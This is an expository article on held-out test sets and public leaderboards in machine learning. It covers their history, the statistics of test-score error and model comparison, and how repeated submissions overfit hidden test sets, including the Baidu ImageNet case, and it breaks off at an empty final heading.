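# Held-out test sets and public leaderboards as evidence that machine-learning models generalise

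## Test sets, benchmarks and leaderboards

A held-out test set is a collection of cases that the builders of a machine-learning model keep out of its training and later use to measure how well it handles new cases. A public leaderboard ranks models by their scores on such a set. Most of the evidence that machine-learning models work comes from test sets and leaderboards. Engineers were already mailing each other shared test data on punch cards around 1960, and the companies that build today's large language models (programs that answer questions and write text) still compete over test scores.

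### Training error and generalisation

Suppose a team wants a program that sorts photographs into ten kinds, including frogs, trucks and ships. Nobody knows how to write down rules for recognising a frog, so the team collects photographs, pays people to label them, and picks a model. A model here is a mathematical function that takes in the pixels of a photograph and outputs one of the ten labels. It contains a great many adjustable numbers, and training sets them. A training program runs the model on a photograph, compares the output with the correct label, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have made the output less wrong. It repeats this for the whole collection, usually many times.

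"Less wrong" needs a measure. A loss is a rule that attaches a penalty to each output, and the simplest one charges 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The average of those penalties over a set of photographs is the error rate: a classifier that mislabels 50 photographs out of 1,000 has an error rate of 5%, or an accuracy of 95%. (Training programs mostly use smoother losses, which also take account of how much confidence the model puts on the right label. A tiny shift in one number rarely flips a label, so a bare count of mistakes gives no hint of which way to go.)

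The error rate on the training photographs, called the training error, is the easiest number to get, but it is no evidence of how the classifier will do on anything else. A model that stored every training photograph with its label and looked up the answers would score 100% on those photographs, but it would have no stored answer for a new one.

Neural networks, the kind of model behind nearly all current systems, can memorise in much the same way. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports an experiment in which ordinary image networks were trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny images in ten classes, after every label had been replaced with a random one. The training settings were unchanged, and the networks fitted the random labels perfectly. Since those labels had no connection with the pictures, nothing the networks learned from them could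 help with a new picture. The networks also fitted the training set perfectly when only some of the labels were randomised, at every proportion tried. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) notes that the training error is low with either true or random labels, and that only the error on images outside the training set shows which network is useful.

The team wants the model to generalise, which means performing well on new cases drawn from the population of interest. The population is the full range of cases the model might face, in the proportions in which they occur. For the classifier, that could be every photograph its users will ever submit. Nobody can collect the whole population, and a team that could would not need a classifier. Hardt and Recht (2021) give the example of sea snails in their textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions*. Anyone who had a record of every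 snail's sex could look it up and would not need to predict it from the rings on the shell. A model's true score is the score it would get on the whole population. A test score is an estimate of the true score, with a margin of error that shrinks as the test set grows.

To get that estimate, the team sets some of its labelled photographs aside before training starts. Of 60,000 it might put 45,000 in the training set, 5,000 in a validation set and 10,000 in the test set. The team usually trains several versions of a model, varying the size of the network and the length of training, and keeps whichever does best on the validation photographs. That choice favours versions that happened to suit those particular 5,000, so the chosen version's validation score tends to be higher than the score it would get on new photographs. The team therefore leaves the test set untouched until it has chosen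 a version, then reports that version's score on the test set. Practitioners call this the holdout method, and the test set is also known as a holdout set.

The estimate is sound only if the test photographs come from the right population and nothing about them has influenced the model. Even NIST, the US standards institute, failed to meet the first condition when it released a large collection of handwritten digits in the 1990s. Census Bureau employees had written the training examples, and high-school students had written the test examples. Hardt and Recht recount that the researchers who turned this collection into MNIST, for years the most familiar test in the field, had to mix the two groups together before splitting them again.

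### From test set to competition

A benchmark is a shared task with fixed test cases and a fixed scoring rule, which lets people compare models from different teams. The word came from computer purchasing. Buyers ran one program on several machines to decide which to buy, according to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by their scores on a benchmark or, in some later versions, by users' votes.

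If the ten-class photograph task became a competition, it would run roughly like this. The organiser publishes the 50,000 labelled photographs that are not in the test set, for entrants to divide between training and validation as they please. It also publishes the 10,000 test photographs, but keeps their labels back. Entrants train whatever they like, run it on the test photographs and upload a file with 10,000 predicted labels. The organiser's computer checks the file against the hidden labels, returns a score and updates the ranking. Entrants look at their position, change something and submit again, often for months. (Many organisers score only part of the test set during the contest and keep the rest for the final result.)

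Organisers do not have to understand the entries, or even see them. They score a method based on elegant theory the same way as a set of improvised tricks, and a newcomer can beat a famous laboratory by submitting one file. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, summarises the arrangement as "anything goes on the training set", with a ranking on the test set as the only check.

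Many benchmarks are less strict than this. The test labels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 are public, so researchers score their own models and report the results in their papers. For several years Yann LeCun, one of MNIST's creators, kept an informal leaderboard on a personal website. In February 1999 it listed test error rates ranging from 12% for a plain linear classifier to 0.7% for a neural network.

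### From punch cards to language models

Hardt and Recht trace the first machine-learning benchmark to Bell Labs in 1959. Bill Highleyman recalls in *Dr. Bill's Doctoral Thesis* (2017) that telephone operators wrote a ticket for every long-distance call, clerks copied the tickets onto punch cards, and the company wanted a machine to do the copying. Highleyman and his colleague Louis Kamentsky collected the 26 capital letters and ten digits from 50 writers, a total of 1,800 characters, and scanned each into a 12-by-12 grid. They used the data to check a recognition method by Woody Bledsoe of Sandia Labs and reported that they could not reproduce his results. Bledsoe asked for the data, trained on 40 of the writers and tested on the other ten, which was possibly the first train-test split. He got about 60% of the characters wrong. Chao Kong Chow of the Burroughs Corporation used the same split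 and got 41.7% wrong, so the two methods could be compared directly. A team at the Stanford Research Institute later reduced the error to 31.7% and found that people misread 15.7% of the same characters. Highleyman's own system correctly read 73% of the digits it had not been fitted to, and Bell Labs closed the project.

Fewer than twenty copies of Highleyman's data may have gone out, and the idea of a shared test largely lapsed in the 1970s. It returned in the mid-1980s, when American funding agencies were wary of artificial intelligence because its results had fallen short of its promises. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, proposed to fund speech recognition on condition that everyone took the same test. Liberman's *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science* describes the resulting "common task" as having a formal numerical measure,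 shared training data and an open competition between approaches. One result was TIMIT, a set of 6,300 recorded sentences from 630 speakers, first released on CD-ROM in December 1988 with its training and test parts already separated.

Accounts of that episode differ. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), DARPA's 1987 speech test helped bring on an "AI winter" because state-of-the-art AI failed to beat cruder statistical methods. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, say the winter came first and credit Wayne with ending it for speech research. They think no other kind of programme could have won American funding at the time. Their order fits the dates better, since funders had already pulled back when the programme began in 1986. Wayne's tests also led researchers to evaluate their own work more often.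 Kenneth Church remembers that researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

Academic machine-learning researchers adopted the practice at about the same time. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download, and researchers used it because they could compare their results with earlier ones. By 1995 some were complaining that the collection encouraged dull papers reporting tiny gains.

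The Netflix Prize made the format widely known. From October 2006 the film-rental company offered a million dollars for better predictions of how its customers would rate films. It released about 100 million ratings and kept about three million others secret. The textbook chapter *Datasets* records that 5,169 teams had made 44,014 submissions by the time Netflix announced the winner in September 2009. The contest also drew attention to matrix factorisation, which describes each customer and each film by a short list of numbers. Researchers had proposed the method for film recommendation in 1998, but few had seen how well it worked until it did well on a trusted leaderboard. Kaggle, a company founded in 2010, later ran hundreds of such contests for other organisations.

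The most consequential benchmark was the ImageNet challenge, held yearly from 2010 to 2017. Its main task used roughly a million photographs in 1,000 classes. In 2012 a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won by a wide margin, and much of the field switched to neural networks. Which method looks best can depend on which test is popular at the time. On the digit-recognition tests of the 1990s, support vector machines did about as well as neural networks, which according to *Datasets* was one reason interest in neural networks faded.

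Unlike an ImageNet entrant, which did one job, a language model will attempt nearly any task that a user can put into words, so its developers report scores on many tests. One of the best known is MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, and chief executives have quoted their models' scores on it to shareholders. Developers also train these models on so much internet text that it is hard to be sure the training data did not include the test questions.

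Benchmark scores have gained authority through all these changes. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) uses Hardt's term, the "iron rule" of machine learning, to describe how a new method gains acceptance largely by beating the best previous score on a recognised test.

### A mistake that worked

According to standard statistical reasoning, this repeated use of test sets should have made the scores misleading. A test score is a fair estimate of a model's performance on new cases if its builders knew nothing about the test cases. Once they change the model in response to a score, the new version depends partly on the test cases, and its score is no longer guaranteed to be a fair estimate. Richard Duda and Peter Hart described this danger in their 1973 textbook as "training on the testing data". In 2017, a standard statistics text still advised readers to keep the test set in a "vault" until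 the end of the analysis.

Researchers have put test sets online and reused them for years. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, and each may have involved many unreported runs. MNIST's 10,000 test images had been in use for over two decades when Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, asked whether hundreds of publications had overfitted to them.

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist and a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". In a 2025 essay for the institute, he argues that anyone who accepts that progress in artificial intelligence is real must also accept that benchmarks have in some sense worked. This inference is weak, because computers also got faster and datasets bigger over the same years, and a field can advance despite poor measurement. There is better support for Hardt's view in the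 finding that models that ranked higher on ImageNet mostly ranked higher on other image datasets too, even though the scores themselves did not carry over. That finding is evidence about which models are better, but not about how good any of them is. Researchers checked it only after they had begun reusing test sets freely, without a theory that predicted the rankings would hold.

Many of the complaints about language-model benchmarks are old. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers published between 1981 and 2024, most of them on language processing, and sorts their concerns about evaluation into 22 recurring kinds. Researchers were already discussing the reuse of test sets in the 1990s. Some of the current dispute may also be less of a disagreement than it looks. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* describes a policy researcher who says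 that a score gives almost no assurance that a model is fit for use, and an engineer who says that the field would have no sense of direction without scores. It treats both as right, because they want different things from the score.

Hardt has also become less comfortable with the method. According to Quanta Magazine's October 2026 summary of his view, benchmarks are "fundamentally broken" but can be repaired. The reasons he gave in the essay for the Max Planck Institute are mostly about language models. The people who run a test no longer know or control what a model saw in training. Combining many tasks into one ranking makes the order so fragile that adding a few weak models can change which strong model comes first. And as models overtake the people who grade them, it gets harder to say what a right answer is. Hardt thinks the field got away with neglecting the theory of benchmarks "mostly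 by sheer luck", and he does not count on that luck lasting. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that raising a score is expensive but well understood, while designing a worthwhile test for the strongest models is not well understood.

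## What a score on unseen data shows

Elementary probability is enough to justify trusting a held-out score, even when nobody knows how the model reaches its outputs. It can also be used to estimate how far off the score is likely to be.

### Why the estimate is fair

Suppose the photograph classifier has a true score of 80%, though the team does not know this. If the team draws one photograph at random from the population, the classifier has an 80% chance of labelling it correctly, since that is what a true score of 80% means. If the team draws 10,000 photographs this way, each has the same 80% chance, so on average the classifier gets 8,000 right and scores 80%. The score will vary slightly from one set of 10,000 to another, but over many sets it averages out to the true score. Statisticians call an estimate with this property unbiased.

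The calculation assumes that the team did not use those photographs to build the classifier. If the network had memorised any of them in training, its chance of labelling those correctly would be close to 100% instead of 80%, and the test score would be too high. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues say in *Guilt Free Data Reuse* that a holdout estimate is valid because the model is independent of the test data.

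The argument applies to any kind of model, from a simple formula to a network with billions of adjustable numbers. It even covers the program that only looks up stored answers, whose test score would correctly show that it is useless. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) write in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that the inference from a low test error to good performance on future cases "underlies essentially all empirical evaluations in machine learning".

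The estimate applies only to one trained model, though, not to the training procedure. Training the same network again from a different random starting point would produce a model with a slightly different true score. *How to judge a competition* (Pavão, 2023) cites work by Bouthillier and colleagues in which these random starts changed scores much less than how the cases were split between the training and test sets.

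### How far off a score can be

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the true value. For example, a test with a single photograph is unbiased, but it can only give a score of 0% or 100%.

The usual measure of precision is the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between the test score and the true score. For a test that marks each case right or wrong, it is √(p(1−p)/n), where n is the number of test cases and p is the true score. Since p is unknown, people use the test score instead. The formula holds because a single right-or-wrong result has a variance of p(1−p), and averaging n independent results divides the variance by n. About 95% of test sets give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true score, so the 95% confidence interval is the test score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

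With 10,000 cases, the margin of error is widest for a model that is right half the time, at about ±1 point. It falls to ±0.8 points at 80% accuracy and ±0.4 at 95%. Smaller tests are much less precise. A score of 79% on 500 cases has a margin of ±3.6 points. HumanEval, a programming test for language models, has only 164 problems, so a score of 84% has a margin of about ±5.6 points.

These margins rely on an approximation that becomes unreliable when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. The formula gives a standard error of zero for a model that gets 500 out of 500 right, yet a model with a true error rate of 0.6% would get all 500 right about one time in twenty. Exact calculations with the binomial distribution avoid this problem. Recht and colleagues used them to show that with 10,000 images the margin is at most about ±1 point at 95% confidence, or ±2 points at 99.99%.

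Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee that needs no approximation. For a fixed model and n independent test cases, the probability that the test score misses the true score by ε or more is at most

2exp(−2nε²).

Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, derives the one-sided form of it in a few steps:

- Call the gap between the true error rate and the test error rate Δ, choose a positive number λ, and look at e^(λΔ), which becomes enormous when the gap is large.
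- A quantity that is never negative cannot often be far above its own average. The probability that Δ reaches ε is therefore at most the average of e^(λΔ) divided by e^(λε).
- For n independent results between 0 and 1, that average is at most e^(λ²/8n).
- The tightest bound comes from setting λ to 4nε, which gives exp(−2nε²).

The factor of 2 in the full version covers gaps in the other direction.

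For 10,000 cases and a gap of 1 point, Hoeffding's bound is 2exp(−2), or 27%. Lowering it to 5% requires a margin of ±1.36 points. This is wider than the ±1 point above because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every possible true score and every test size. The bound depends only on the margin and the number of cases. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) states the same result as a theorem about networks, but its proof starts by fixing one classifier and makes no further use of the network's structure.

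In both formulas, the number of test cases needed grows with the inverse square of the margin. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, and, as Pavão points out, one more decimal place takes a hundred times as many. Narrowing the margin from ±1 point to ±0.1 points, for example, raises the number from 10,000 to about a million.

More accurate models also need larger test sets. As accuracy rises, the margin of error shrinks in percentage points, but the error rate shrinks faster, so the margin grows relative to the few errors that distinguish good models. Pavão cites a rule of thumb from Guyon and colleagues that the number of test cases should be 100 divided by the best classifier's error rate. An error rate of 5% requires 2,000 cases, and 1% requires 10,000. In both cases the best classifier makes about a hundred mistakes, enough to estimate its error rate to within about a fifth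 of its value. In an experiment with entries from the AutoDL Challenge, a machine-learning contest, Pavão drew 5,000 random samples of test cases at each test size and checked how much the ranking of the entries changed. Rankings from fewer than 1,000 cases were unstable, and on most of the contest's datasets they stabilised by about 10,000.

Language models add another source of noise, because the same model can answer the same question differently each time. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) separates the variance due to the choice of questions from the variance in the model's answers. Averaging several answers to each question reduces only the second kind. In Miller's example, where the chance of a right answer varies evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of repeats can cut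 it by more than two-thirds, so any further reduction requires more questions.

### Guarantees that need no test set

Theorists have long tried to do without a test set by proving that a model's training error must be close to its true error. The classical method measures how flexible a class of models is, for example by its VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that models in the class can label in every possible way. If the number of training cases is much larger than the VC dimension, no model in the class can do much better on the training cases than on new ones. This guarantee is in one way stronger than a holdout test because, as Dwork and colleagues note, it holds however the analyst picks a model from the class.

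For large networks, these guarantees are almost useless. Ignoring constants, the gap they allow is about √(d/n), where d is the VC dimension and n is the number of training cases. A network's VC dimension grows at least as fast as its number of adjustable weights. With a million weights and 50,000 training images, the formula gives a gap of more than 400 percentage points, although the largest possible gap is 100.

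The random-label experiment on CIFAR-10 shows a limit on theoretical guarantees that better algebra cannot remove. A guarantee calculated only from a network's design, its number of training images and its training error must be the same whether the labels were true or random, because those three inputs are the same in both cases. The network trained on random labels gets nine out of ten new images wrong, so the guarantee cannot rule out a 90% error rate for the network trained on true labels.

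Guarantees that also depend on the trained weights can differ between the two networks. Hardt and Recht present one that multiplies together the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch its input. If each layer can double its input, twenty layers contribute a factor of about a million. They report that the resulting measure of complexity is somewhat correlated with how well networks generalise, but see no reason to think it is the right one.

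Even for simple models, the VC bound is much looser than Hoeffding's bound, which makes no allowance for fitting the model to the data. Gorriz ran simulations with linear classifiers whose true error rate was about 22%. With 200 cases, the VC bound on the error rate was 100%. With 5,000 cases it was 44.1%, while Hoeffding's bound was 23.9%. A team can use the tighter bound only if it has kept its test cases out of training, and setting aside a few thousand cases for this is usually worth it.

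### Comparing two models on the same cases

Most readers of a leaderboard want to know whether one model is better than another. If each model has its own test set, the errors in both scores add to the uncertainty in the difference. Suppose both models are right about 80% of the time and one leads by 1 percentage point. With n cases in each test set, the standard error of the difference is √(0.32/n), so each model needs about 12,300 cases for that lead to equal 1.96 standard errors.

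Comparing two models takes far fewer cases if both are tested on the same ones. Suppose the models' results differ on 10% of 3,800 cases, or 380. The cases that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the difference between the scores. Of the 380, model A gets 209 right and model B gets the other 171, so A leads by 38 cases, or 1 point. If the models were equally good, each of the 380 would be like a coin toss, and chance alone would typically produce a lead of about √380, or 19.5 cases, one way or the other. A lead of 38 is almost twice that, which is roughly the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance. About 3,800 shared cases therefore provide as much evidence of a 1-point difference as two separate sets of 12,300.

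The paired comparison needs fewer cases because the models tend to get the same cases wrong. Two models that are each right 80% of the time and make unrelated mistakes would differ on 32% of cases. With 32% in place of 10%, the required number goes back up to 12,300. Real models' mistakes overlap much more. The 66 ImageNet models compared in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) differed on about 15% of images on average. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends the paired method for general use because it adds precision without requiring anything extra. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), pairing can make a comparison several times more powerful.

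A careful planner would choose more than 3,800 or 12,300 cases, because at those sizes a measured gap of exactly 1 point is only just significant. If the true gap is 1 point, the measured gap will be smaller than that about half the time, and the test will miss a real difference. Detecting a true 1-point gap 80% of the time takes about 7,800 shared cases, or 25,100 per model with separate test sets. Miller gives a general formula for choosing the test size, which also has the square of the gap in the denominator. In Miller's worked example, detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new language-model tests should have at least 1,000. By the same formula, detecting a 1-point gap takes about 8,700.

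Many tests are smaller than this. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library for comparing language models, with a calculator for the number of questions needed. It builds on a 2020 finding by Card and colleagues that standard-sized test sets in language processing are too small to detect many of the differences that papers report as significant.

Miller uses two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show how statistical analysis can change a conclusion. Galleon is 2.5 points ahead on a mathematics test with 5,000 questions, 3.1 points behind on HumanEval and 2.7 points behind on a multilingual mathematics test. Someone counting wins would choose Dreadnought. But paired analysis gives a 95% interval of 1.2 to 3.8 points for Galleon's lead, while both of Dreadnought's leads could be due to chance.

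This analysis requires each model's result on every question, but most leaderboards and technical reports give only averages. Contest prizes can also depend on gaps too small to confirm with an ordinary test set. In a Kaggle contest on detecting wheat in photographs, described by Pavão, the top three entrants shared $15,000, and a score difference of 0.0001 separated third place from fourth. If those scores had been plain accuracies and the two entries had differed on only 1% of cases, the difference would have needed nearly four million test cases to reach significance.

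### Many models fixed in advance

A benchmark scores many models. Suppose a team chooses k models, or k combinations of training settings, before it sees any test score. For each model, the probability that its score on n test examples is off by ε or more is at most 2exp(−2nε²). By the union bound, the probability that at least one score is off by that much is at most the sum of these k bounds, 2k·exp(−2nε²). This holds even if the models are closely related.

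The largest error among the scores of k models on n test cases is of order √(log k / n), which grows very slowly with k. With 10,000 test cases and 95% confidence, the guaranteed margin is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.0 for a hundred, 2.5 for ten thousand and 3.0 for a million. Researchers can therefore score a huge number of models accurately on one test set, as long as nobody uses the scores to decide which models to try next.

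Mania and colleagues calculated how many models researchers could test on ImageNet's usual evaluation set of 50,000 images with a 95% chance that every score would be within 1 percentage point of the model's true accuracy. They assumed that every model had a true accuracy of 75.6%, the average for their 66 models, and got 257,397. Hoeffding's bound gives only about 550. Their figure is higher because they used exact binomial probabilities, and at 75.6% accuracy a gap of 1 point is more than five standard errors. A single fixed model's score would be that far off about once in five million tests.

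The calculation does not apply to a normal leaderboard, where entrants see their scores and then change their models. The guarantee there is much weaker. Even when models are fixed in advance, the highest of many scores tends to overstate that model's performance on new data, although the bound limits by how much.

### Conditions that can fail

All of these formulas assume that the test cases are independent, representative of the population, and scored correctly.

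Test questions are often not independent because they come in groups. DROP, a reading test for language models, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong at once. When Miller allowed for this using real results from Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.44 points to 1.34, so the questions gave only as much information as about 1,000 independent ones. On the multilingual mathematics test, which has 250 problems in each of ten languages, the correct standard error was almost twice the simple one. Miller concludes that some of the confidence intervals in Meta's report on its Llama 3 models are probably too narrow. Analysts also underestimate the standard error if they count repeated answers to one question as separate cases. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites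 a 2026 study by Messing, which found that typical language-model evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, making the real margin of error roughly twice the published one.

A test score can mislead when data from the same group, such as one patient, appears in both the training and test sets. Pavão describes a collection of microscope images of cells, with many images from each patient. If researchers split the images at random, most patients will have images in both sets, and the model can score well by recognising features of particular patients. It may then do much worse on new patients, the people it is meant for. To prevent this, researchers have to put all of a patient's images in the same set.

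A representative sample is harder to secure, because no formula can detect an unrepresentative one. Miller treats the questions in a test as random draws from an imaginary, infinite pool, but for most language-model tests, people wrote the questions or gathered them wherever they could. Recht and colleagues divide the difference between a model's scores on two test sets into sampling error, the effect of having tuned the model to the older test, and the difference between the two populations. Standard errors and Hoeffding's bound cover only sampling error. Adding cases from the wrong population shrinks the margin of error without bringing the score closer to what the model would get on the population the team cares about.

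Scoring errors do not average out either. A benchmark measures agreement with its answer key, so if 2% of the key is wrong, a perfect model will score 98%, however many cases there are. Two models 1 point apart near the top of such a test may differ mainly in how often they reproduce the key's mistakes. About 49,000 online workers labelled ImageNet, and 118 of the 1,000 classes in its main challenge are breeds of dog. Hardt and Recht report that researchers who later compared people with models on these images had to ask American Kennel Club experts to identify some of the breeds.

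## How repeated submissions overfit a hidden test set

An entrant can work out hidden labels from scores alone. Suppose a test has 4,000 yes-or-no labels. The entrant submits a file that answers "no" every time, then the same file with the first answer changed to "yes". If the score goes up by 1/4,000, the first label is "yes", and if it goes down, the label is "no". By repeating this for each answer, the entrant can produce a perfect file after about 4,000 submissions without looking at a single case. Cleverer schemes need fewer submissions. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, cite a classical result that the number of scores needed for n labels grows only in proportion to n/log n, which means several hundred for 4,000 labels.

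Teams that aren't trying to extract labels still pick up some of this information. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes how a team refines its current approach when its score improves and tries something else when its score drops. Suppose two versions of a model are equally good, but one happens to suit the test cases slightly better. The team keeps that version and builds on it, so the next model's score also benefits from the chance fit. With a different sample of test cases, the team might have kept the other version.

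Once earlier test scores have influenced the model, it is no longer independent of the test set, so Hoeffding's inequality and the other error bounds do not apply to it. Its test score can then differ from its true score, and this gap is called adaptive overfitting.

### Wacky boosting

In 2015 Hardt published a simple method for climbing a public leaderboard without looking at the data, and named it "wacky boosting". (Boosting is an established technique for combining many weak predictors into a strong one.) It applies to contests that use one part of the test set, the public split, for the live ranking and the rest, the private split, for the final one. For yes-or-no labels it has three steps:

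1. Submit k files of answers chosen by tossing a coin.
2. Keep the files with a public error below 50%.
3. For each case, take the majority answer among the kept files, and submit the result.

With 4,000 public labels and 700 random files, the final file has a public error of about 0.41. Its error on all other cases stays at 0.50 because its predictions there are still random. Blum and Hardt (2015) simulated the method in *The Ladder* with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which counted towards the public score. The public error fell steadily with more submissions, while the error on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to 0.5.

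The size of the gain follows from the standard error introduced earlier:

- A random file is right half the time on average, with a standard error of 1/(2√n). For 4,000 labels that is 0.79 points.
- Keeping only the better half of the files selects for luck. The average kept file is about 0.8 standard errors above 50%, or roughly 0.4/√n, which gives it a public accuracy of 50.63%.
- About k/2 files remain, here 350, and each has a 50.63% chance of being right on any given public case. Right votes therefore outnumber wrong ones by about 0.4k/√n on average, or 4.4 votes.
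- Chance moves that lead up or down by about √(k/2), or 19 votes. The average lead is thus 0.24 of its typical fluctuation, and a lead of that relative size makes the majority right about 59% of the time.

In general, the gain is about 0.23√(k/n) as long as it is small. Each kept file contains only a little information about the labels, but all of the kept files lean towards the correct labels, so the vote combines their small advantages.

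For k models fixed in advance and n test cases, the largest gap between public and true error grows only as √(log k / n). With 700 models and 4,000 cases, the guaranteed margin is 3.6 points at 95% confidence. This guarantee covers the 700 random files because they were chosen before anyone saw a score, and the luckiest would typically have a public error of about 47.5%. The majority-vote file, which was built using the scores, is off by more than 9 points. Reaching the same public score by luck alone would take more than 10³⁰ random files. Quadrupling the submissions to 2,800 would lower the luckiest random file's public error only to about 47.2%, but the majority vote's would fall to 32%.

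No strategy can improve much on this scaling with k and n. Hardt and Recht prove this by counting the possible submissions. A score on n cases can take only n+1 values, so if an entrant follows a fixed rule for reacting to scores, there are at most n+1 possible second submissions, (n+1)² possible third ones, and so on. Anyone who knew the rule could list all of these before seeing the test set, so the bound for models fixed in advance applies to the whole list. The logarithm of the list's length is about k·log(n+1), which gives a maximum error of order √(k·log(n+1)/n). For 700 submissions and 4,000 cases, this is about 85 points, which makes the guarantee practically useless.

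### Rounding and extra classes

Kaggle rounded its public scores to five decimal places, partly to limit this kind of leakage. On 4,000 cases, one more right answer changes the score by 0.00025, so five digits are enough to work out the exact number of right answers. Coarser rounding would not have helped much either, because wacky boosting uses only whether a file scored above or below 50%. If Kaggle had rounded to whole percentage points, just over half of the random files would still have shown a score other than 50%, and those files are the most informative. Blum and Hardt prove that the method works if the reported scores are accurate to within about 1/√n, or 0.016 for 4,000 cases. Five-digit rounding meets that condition for any test set of up to ten billion cases.

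A test set is harder to overfit when it has more than two classes. Feldman and colleagues show that the number of submissions needed for a given amount of overfitting grows at least in proportion to the number of classes, if the attacker starts with no knowledge of the labels. A real attacker, however, usually starts with a decent model. To test this case on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Feldman and colleagues took a standard model with about 75% accuracy and attacked only the choice between the two labels it ranked highest for each image, which made the problem almost binary. Their best attack raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points after 5,000 submissions. They think a well-intentioned researcher is unlikely to do anything so elaborate by accident.

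### The Heritage Health Prize simulation

Hardt also simulated using the method in a real contest, the $3 million Heritage Health Prize, which Kaggle ran from 2011 to 2013. Entrants had to predict how long patients would spend in hospital. In the simulation, 700 submissions improved an entry's score from 0.462 to 0.452 (lower is better), which would have moved it from rank 146 to rank 6 on the public leaderboard. One real team made 671 submissions. The public ranking did not decide who won the money, and the method would not have improved the score on the private split.

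For this contest, Hardt generalised the method to start from two existing entries. Each submission picks every patient's prediction at random from one of the two entries, and the final vote uses only the mixtures that score better than the average of the two. The binary version is the special case in which one entry is all "yes" and the other all "no".

The ranks depend heavily on assumptions, because Hardt did not have the contest's labels. In the notebook *The Leaderboard Problem*, Hardt invented labels for about 21,300 patients, 30% of the test set. Most had no hospital stay, and the rest had stays drawn from a simple distribution fitted to two figures that Kaggle had published: the score for predicting zero for everybody, and the value of the best constant prediction. The all-zeros score is the square root of an average, but Hardt mistakenly fitted the distribution without squaring it.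 As a result, about 9% of the simulated patients went to hospital, for up to 61 days, whereas the correct calculation gives 18%, for up to about 8 days.

A more serious weakness is that Hardt made the two starting entries by adding separate random noise to the simulated true answers. Their errors were therefore largely unrelated, which is ideal for the attack because each entry can correct the other. Two real models tend to be wrong about the same patients, and Hardt notes that the improvement is small if the entries are too similar. The simulation shows that the method can be adapted to a contest with numerical predictions and a realistic number of submissions, but a real entrant might have climbed far fewer than 140 places.

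### Keeping what scored well

A team can overfit in much the same way without knowing about wacky boosting. Suppose it starts with coin-toss answers to the 4,000 cases, changes a random 1% of them before each submission, and keeps the change whenever the public score improves. After 700 submissions, the public error would be down to about 0.39, slightly lower than wacky boosting achieves, but the error on other cases would still be 0.50.

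Many teams follow this routine with real models, adjusting something, submitting, and keeping the adjustment if the score goes up. They also often combine their best-scoring models by averaging or voting, and Mania and colleagues point out that the worst-case strategy resembles this selective ensembling. But a deliberate attacker chooses submissions to learn about the labels from their scores, whereas an ordinary team mostly tries changes that it expects to improve the model. A change that really helps also raises the score on new cases, so only the part of the gain that came from luck is overfitting.

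Overfitting also depends on how large an improvement a team requires before it adopts a new model. A team that accepts every tiny rise will adopt many changes that scored higher only by luck. Blum and Hardt suggest that reuse often does little harm because many analysts only check whether their latest model is well above their previous best, and so take little information from each score. Their proposed remedy, the Ladder, is a leaderboard that reports a new score only when it is clearly above the team's previous best. Researchers who collected new test sets for popular benchmarks have indeed found much less overfitting than the worst case allows.

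### Baidu and the ImageNet server

The best-known case of excessive submission involved the Chinese search company Baidu. ImageNet's organisers kept the labels of the challenge's test images on a server and let each group submit twice a week. On 19 May 2015, they announced that one group had got round this limit by creating several accounts (ImageNet, 2015). On 2 June they identified the group as a Baidu team and reported that it had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, including more than 40 in five days in March. The limit would have allowed about 48 submissions over the whole period.

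The organisers ruled that Baidu's results were not directly comparable with other groups' and asked the company not to submit to the server or enter the challenge for 12 months. Baidu's team apologised for what it called a mistake. Baidu later fired a team leader who, according to the company's statement in the South China Morning Post, had told junior engineers to break the limit.

Baidu broke the rules deliberately, and the organisers described two advantages that a team can gain from extra submissions. It can pick the best of many nearly identical models, and it can use test results to decide what to develop next. Nothing in their account suggests that Baidu used random files or tried to reconstruct labels. The organisers called the first advantage "small but potentially significant", but did not estimate how much Baidu had gained. Even a small gain could have mattered, since the BBC's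 *Chinese search giant Baidu disqualified from AI test* gives error rates for its closest rivals, Google and Microsoft, that are only 0.14 points apart.

### ARC Prize's hundred tasks

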